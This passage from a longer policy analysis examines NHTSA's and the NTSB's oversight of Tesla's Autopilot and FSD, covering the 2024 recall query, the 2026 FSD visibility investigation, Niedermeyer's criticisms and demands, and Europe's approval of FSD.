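Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla, in its defect notice, disagreed with NHTSA's findings on driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings and alerts. Tesla also conceded in the notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and NHTSA described its own analysis as consistent with that conclusion. But they agreed less than this suggests, since Tesla's wording emphasizes driver misuse, while NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design for inviting it.

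Critics doubted that more warnings would help much. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that people have little left to do mentally once a system takes over the steering. A driver can look at the road and still be "a million miles away", she said, and no monitoring technology can force anyone to pay attention. If she is right, better driver-monitoring cameras would not be enough either, and Tesla would have to restrict where Autopilot works or change how it shares steering with the driver.

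NHTSA responded to criticism of the remedy by saying that the law leaves its design to the manufacturer. That is a fair account of how recalls work, but the agency doesn't have to be satisfied with the result. Within five months it was investigating Tesla's remedy.

### The recall query

NHTSA opened the recall query on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer. About 1.8 million cars counted as remedied by the start of May, so 20 crashes in a few months show only that the update had not eliminated any of the three types.

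The agency's engineers obscured the cabin camera, compared cars with and without the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. They also found that a driver could turn the single-pull setting on or off while the car was moving. The setting was meant to remedy mode confusion, but on cars already on the road it was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, so it didn't help owners who never did.

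Tesla had also released two relevant updates outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left out the fixes. If the recall had included them, Tesla would have had to report how many cars had received them. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks, and NHTSA planned to examine that change too.

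NHTSA's letter of 6 May 2024 contained 17 requests, with answers due by 1 July. The agency asked Tesla to explain why owners could reverse the single-pull setting, what expertise in human behaviour the company had used, and how it learned of crashes. It also asked for mileage with and without Autopilot, and with and without the recall remedy. With accurate figures, the agency could make the before-and-after comparison it got wrong in 2017.

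As of early December 2026, NHTSA is not known to have closed the query or sought a further recall. The query appears to have been open for 31 months, longer than the 28 months from the preliminary evaluation to the recall. This delay is harder to excuse because most of the investigative groundwork had been done by the time of the recall.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 vehicles as remedied by January 2026, almost 99 percent of the total. The figure measures installation and includes cars that Tesla inspected and found not to need the remedy. A car counts as remedied even if its owner leaves the single-pull setting off, and the figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

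In a 2024 comment in Ars Technica, Niedermeyer said that the query could lead to a costly hardware fix. There was good reason to expect one, because software cannot add a camera to a car that lacks one and NHTSA's tests had cast doubt on the new warnings. No hardware recall is known to have followed. That does not prove him wrong, since he said only that a fix was possible, but so far Tesla has had to do little in response to the query beyond answering NHTSA's questions.

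### FSD in fog, glare and dust

The recall query excludes FSD, which NHTSA is investigating separately. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 3,203,754. FSD has software that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software fails in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It is examining nine crashes and has six more incidents to analyse. Niedermeyer is not known to have commented on the case.

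One of the nine crashes killed someone on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day, according to an NHTSA passage quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. When the agency upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

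The upgrade came as Musk was preparing to launch the Cybercab, as Newsday (2026) noted. Warning the driver is no solution there.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerned an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the document with Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras. The document's title suggests, but does not prove, that Tesla's engineers opposed the decision. NHTSA has the document and considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

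NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain why it changed the alert drivers see when FSD's performance is degraded, and to provide any safety tests of the change. In 2024, Tesla turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This seems to have made the warning easier to miss, although Tesla may have been trying to reduce false alarms.

NHTSA also asked whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has. Tesla had claimed on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk had replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The agency is now asking about specific encouragement to look away from the road, whereas in the Autopilot case it had criticised a product name.

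Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about the radar document and the nine crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September the day after Tesla asked. The extension is the latest known step in the case.

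## The changes he asked for and what became of them

Niedermeyer has written much more about what NHTSA got wrong than about what it should do instead, and he does not seem to have published a full programme of reform. In January 2022 he told Current Affairs "I wish I had more answers" about how society could set limits on Tesla's behaviour.

Niedermeyer made one explicit demand of NHTSA, in February 2019, after outsiders had examined the data behind the 40 percent claim. He wrote that the agency "or its Inspector General" had to explain what had happened and take "concrete steps to rebuild public trust", but he did not specify the steps. Readers have to infer his other wishes from his criticism of Tesla.

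| Change | Demanded or implied | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the 40 percent claim | Demanded | February 2019 |
| Steps to rebuild trust in NHTSA | Demanded, without details | February 2019 |
| Effective driver monitoring | Implied | February 2019 and January 2022 |
| Limits on where the system works | Implied | February 2019 and January 2022 |
| Names that don't overstate what it can do | Implied | January 2022 |
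| Trained operators for unfinished systems | Implied | January 2022 |

His new book may go further. In it he argues that Musk's approach was dishonest, impossible and dangerous from the start, according to *Elon Musk's Self-Driving Dead End* (Cooper, 2026). The summary from BenBella Books mentions no proposals for reform. Niedermeyer also doesn't seem to have called for the government to approve cars before sale, although his complaint that officials take companies at their word might lead to that proposal.

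### The argument about attention

The implied demands rest largely on one argument, which he set out most fully in the 2022 interview. Watching an automated system in case it fails is a "vigilance task". As the system improves, failures become rarer and the person has less reason to stay alert. Niedermeyer says that, given enough time, everyone stops paying attention and the system encounters something it can't handle. The driver must then understand what is happening around the car and correct the problem almost instantly.

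He argues that watching is a different task from driving and that humans are worse at it, so he doesn't attribute lapses in attention to character or driving skill. If he is right, telling drivers to be careful will not be enough, and the company has to design the system so that lapses are rarer and do less harm.

The claim about attention is plausible as a tendency, but "everyone" is too strong. An MIT study reported high "functional vigilance" among Autopilot users, though a headline in The Drive warned of "massive caveats". NHTSA later found that most drivers braked too late or not at all, but that finding covered people who had crashed, so it cannot show how many others were watching the road.

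Niedermeyer's account of professional test drivers also complicates his claim. He said the good safety record of experimental automated cars was "100% down to" their human operators, who trained for weeks or months, and the managers who supported them. If so, people can learn to keep watch, at least when it is their job and someone checks on them. But the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had an operator on board, so paying someone to watch isn't enough by itself.

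The claim that inattention is common and predictable, and that companies must therefore plan for it, is easier to defend than the claim that it is inevitable for everyone. If it were inevitable, better monitoring would not help much, and every company should have dropped Level 2 systems as Google did. NHTSA took a position close to the weaker claim in 2024, when it called misuse of Autopilot foreseeable.

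Niedermeyer's criticism of names relies on an experiment, apparently by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs. In his telling, researchers gave two groups the same system but introduced it to one as "autonodrive", which was basically self-driving, and to the other as something like "drive-assist", which was there to help. He said the first group used it less safely but gave no figures. By his description the groups also heard different explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. It does support his broader point that what a company tells drivers affects how they use its product. If so, Musk's public statements may matter as much as the word "Autopilot".

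### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB came to similar conclusions by investigating individual crashes. In September 2017 its chairman said that "operational limitations" had played a "major role" in Joshua Brown's death, according to Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). Tesla could not ensure that the driver was paying attention, even at high speed, or using Autopilot only on suitable roads. The NTSB also examined what data regulators would need to judge the safety of automated vehicles, including how far they drive, a figure NHTSA had got wrong in January.

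The NTSB asked six carmakers to improve driver monitoring and restrict where their Level 2 systems could operate. By 25 February 2020, Tesla had gone 882 days without formally responding, according to Duffy (2020). At a hearing that day, covered by KQED, the NTSB's chairman said Tesla was the only one of the six that had not responded.

The hearing concerned Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 when his Model X hit a highway divider. According to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), he had used Autopilot continuously for 18 minutes and 55 seconds before the crash. Investigators found that he had been playing a game on his phone. Tesla's cars checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. An NTSB specialist in human performance called this "a poor surrogate measure", since a driver can hold the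 wheel without looking at the road.

Another fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 was much like Brown's. Tesla told the NTSB that Autopilot had not consistently tracked the truck crossing the car's path. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about eight seconds, too briefly to trigger a warning, according to CleanTechnica's *NTSB Finds Plenty Of Blame To Go Around In Tesla Autopilot Deaths* (2020). At 60 miles an hour, a car covers some 700 feet in eight seconds, so a driver could avoid a warning and still have no time to react.

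The NTSB's chairman attributed the deaths both to drivers' overreliance on Autopilot and to its design, so Niedermeyer is only half right when he suggests that the board rejected Tesla's practice of blaming drivers. After Huang's death, the board also wanted devices that lock phones while people drive and policies against distracted driving from employers such as Apple. These were among nine recommendations described in Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020).

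The NTSB's criticism of NHTSA was similar to Niedermeyer's. It described the agency's hands-off approach to driver assistance as "misguided", because the government was waiting for problems to appear before acting. It also called for an evaluation of whether Autopilot posed an "unreasonable risk to safety", which is the legal test for a defect. NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation 18 months later.

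Tesla told investigators that limits on which roads a system can be used on do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver chooses where to use them, The Drive reported. This is consistent with the driver's legal responsibility for the car. But Tesla knew more than any owner about where Autopilot was likely to fail, and the driver's responsibility was no reason to withhold a safeguard.

Tesla told Fortune (2019) that it had adjusted the intervals between Autopilot's attention warnings and that, according to its own data, drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. As described earlier, that comparison is weak because Autopilot is used mostly on safer roads. Still, Niedermeyer exaggerated when he told The War on Cars that Tesla had "done nothing" about the NTSB's findings.

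### Where his demands stand in 2026

NHTSA's only known explanation of the 40 percent claim dates from May 2018, nine months before Niedermeyer demanded one, and no inspector general's report on the claim is known. The agency has done more to earn trust in other ways. It now collects reports of individual crashes, and in 2024 it published a detailed analysis of Autopilot that included its counts and their limitations. These count as the "concrete steps" he asked for, though NHTSA did not present them as a response to him.

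The argument over statistics continues with FSD. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office, lawmakers urged NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims for FSD and strengthen its reporting requirements. Musk had displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", and Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using FSD ten times safer than one driven by a human. The lawmakers think Tesla's methods inflate the advantage. This time NHTSA has not endorsed Tesla's figures, but it still lacks the routine mileage data it would need to check them.

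Driver monitoring has improved without a federal standard that requires it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars now track the driver's eyes and head as well as the steering. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the changes Tesla made in the 2023 recall are adequate.

In May 2026 the Model Y passed NHTSA's new benchmark for driver assistance, but this has little to do with Niedermeyer's complaint. The benchmark seems to consist of the tests for blind-spot warning, blind-spot intervention, lane keeping and pedestrian braking that NHTSA added to its consumer ratings programme. Those features help a person who is driving, and a car can pass all the tests even if drivers stop watching the road when they use FSD.

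NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep or otherwise disengaged in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, along with 13 citations issued to drivers in California. Videos that people chose to post can't show how common the behaviour is, but they fit Niedermeyer's 2022 remark that FSD had avoided a crash only because it was "so incredibly janky" that nobody could trust it. One owner who sleeps while FSD is running told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

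On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about the videos. According to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from his office, he asked how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers using Autopilot or FSD, and what findings would lead NHTSA to treat the driver monitoring as a defect. The second question is more useful because the agency has no published threshold. He asked for a reply by 30 September, but a single member of Congress cannot compel NHTSA to act.

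Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla reportedly shows to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." NHTSA had apparently already raised this with Tesla, in a letter filed under the preliminary evaluation of FSD that ended in March 2026. The agency was concerned that Tesla was promoting the system to people unfit to supervise it, contrary to the company's own manuals. The message may persuade a drowsy driver to keep going. Tesla could reply that the driver is already on the road and may be safer if the car does the steering, which might be true for the few minutes it takes to find somewhere to stop.

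No known federal rule restricts the roads on which a Level 2 system can operate. NHTSA's recall query does cover Autopilot's use in what the agency, when it opened the case, called "environments the system is not designed for". Senators have asked for more, urging the agency in a letter published by Senator Markey's office in April 2024 to use its existing powers before people came to harm. An article in Scientific American argued for rules that would confine Autopilot to roads where it had proved safe and allow it to run only while cameras showed the driver looking ahead.

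FSD has made this demand partly outdated, because a highway-only limit would suit Autopilot but not FSD. Useful limits for FSD would probably restrict its use in conditions such as fog and glare, the subject of NHTSA's current investigation.

The names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems have changed more than the limits on where drivers can use them. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving, and in February 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. NHTSA criticised the Autopilot name in 2024 but didn't make Tesla change it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey have asked more than once for a requirement that the name not mislead drivers, according to Capitol Releases.

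Niedermeyer's point about trained operators has had the least effect on private owners. In 2022 he objected to Tesla choosing FSD testers by how well they drove, since a good driver is not necessarily good at supervising a machine. American owners can now use FSD without federally required training.

### Approval before sale

The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets out a case for government review of driving systems before sale. Existing law assumes an active driver, which becomes less accurate when a system takes over much of the driving. The history of Autopilot strengthens the case. Tesla sold it for eight years before the recall, and NHTSA needed hundreds of crashes to build its evidence. Prior approval would have required Tesla to show that drivers would keep watching before it sold Autopilot, and the burden of any delay would have fallen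 on Tesla.

Defenders of self-certification can argue that the manufacturer knows its product best and should remain fully responsible for it. A government examiner would also struggle to assess software that changes every few weeks, and delay leads to more deaths if the new system is safer than the drivers it replaces. JURIST's *Body Counts, Benchmarks & Teslas* (2021) considers the harder question of whether NHTSA should allow a machine that drives worse than humans today if the data would save more lives later. Most of the people it injures would be strangers who never agreed to the experiment. A company could also gather much of the data with trained operators, as Niedermeyer says Tesla's competitors do.

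NHTSA's own record is another reason for caution. In 2017 the agency wrote one careless sentence that Tesla used as a safety claim for years. A formal certificate would carry more weight, so a mistake in it could do more damage.

Most of what Niedermeyer seems to want may not require approval before sale. NHTSA could write a binding standard for driver monitoring and require manufacturers to certify that their cars meet it, as it does for brakes. The lack of a standard is a more serious gap than the lack of pre-sale approval, because without a standard an examiner would have little to check the car against.

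### Europe's approval of FSD

Europe both sets a standard and requires prior approval. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, a rule for driver-assistance systems. Popa reports that the process took 18 months and involved more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on.

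Prior approval therefore made some difference. Tesla's American customers were already trying out FSD on public roads in January 2022, more than four years before the Dutch decision. The tutorial and quiz also provide a little of the training Niedermeyer thought necessary, but far less than the weeks or months that professional operators receive. But the Dutch authority still allowed private owners to use a Level 2 system on city streets, the arrangement he considers dangerous.

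It is too early to say whether Europe's process has made FSD safer. The test driving covered 1.6 million kilometres, or about a million miles. That is far too little to establish a crash rate, because the Teslas in NHTSA's 2017 data had only about one airbag deployment per million miles. RDW must have relied mainly on its requirements and on tests of particular situations.

The Dutch process was also less open than Niedermeyer would presumably like. Tesla asked in 2024 for the assessment to remain confidential, and it still is. NHTSA at least publishes its questions to Tesla and the reasons for its decisions, though it withholds many of Tesla's answers. A government could make publication a condition of prior approval, but the Dutch case shows that approval doesn't guarantee openness.

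Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. Together with the Netherlands, they have about 42 million people. If RDW made a mistake, it now affects all six countries, and outside researchers cannot check the file for it the way Randy Whitfield checked NHTSA's spreadsheet.
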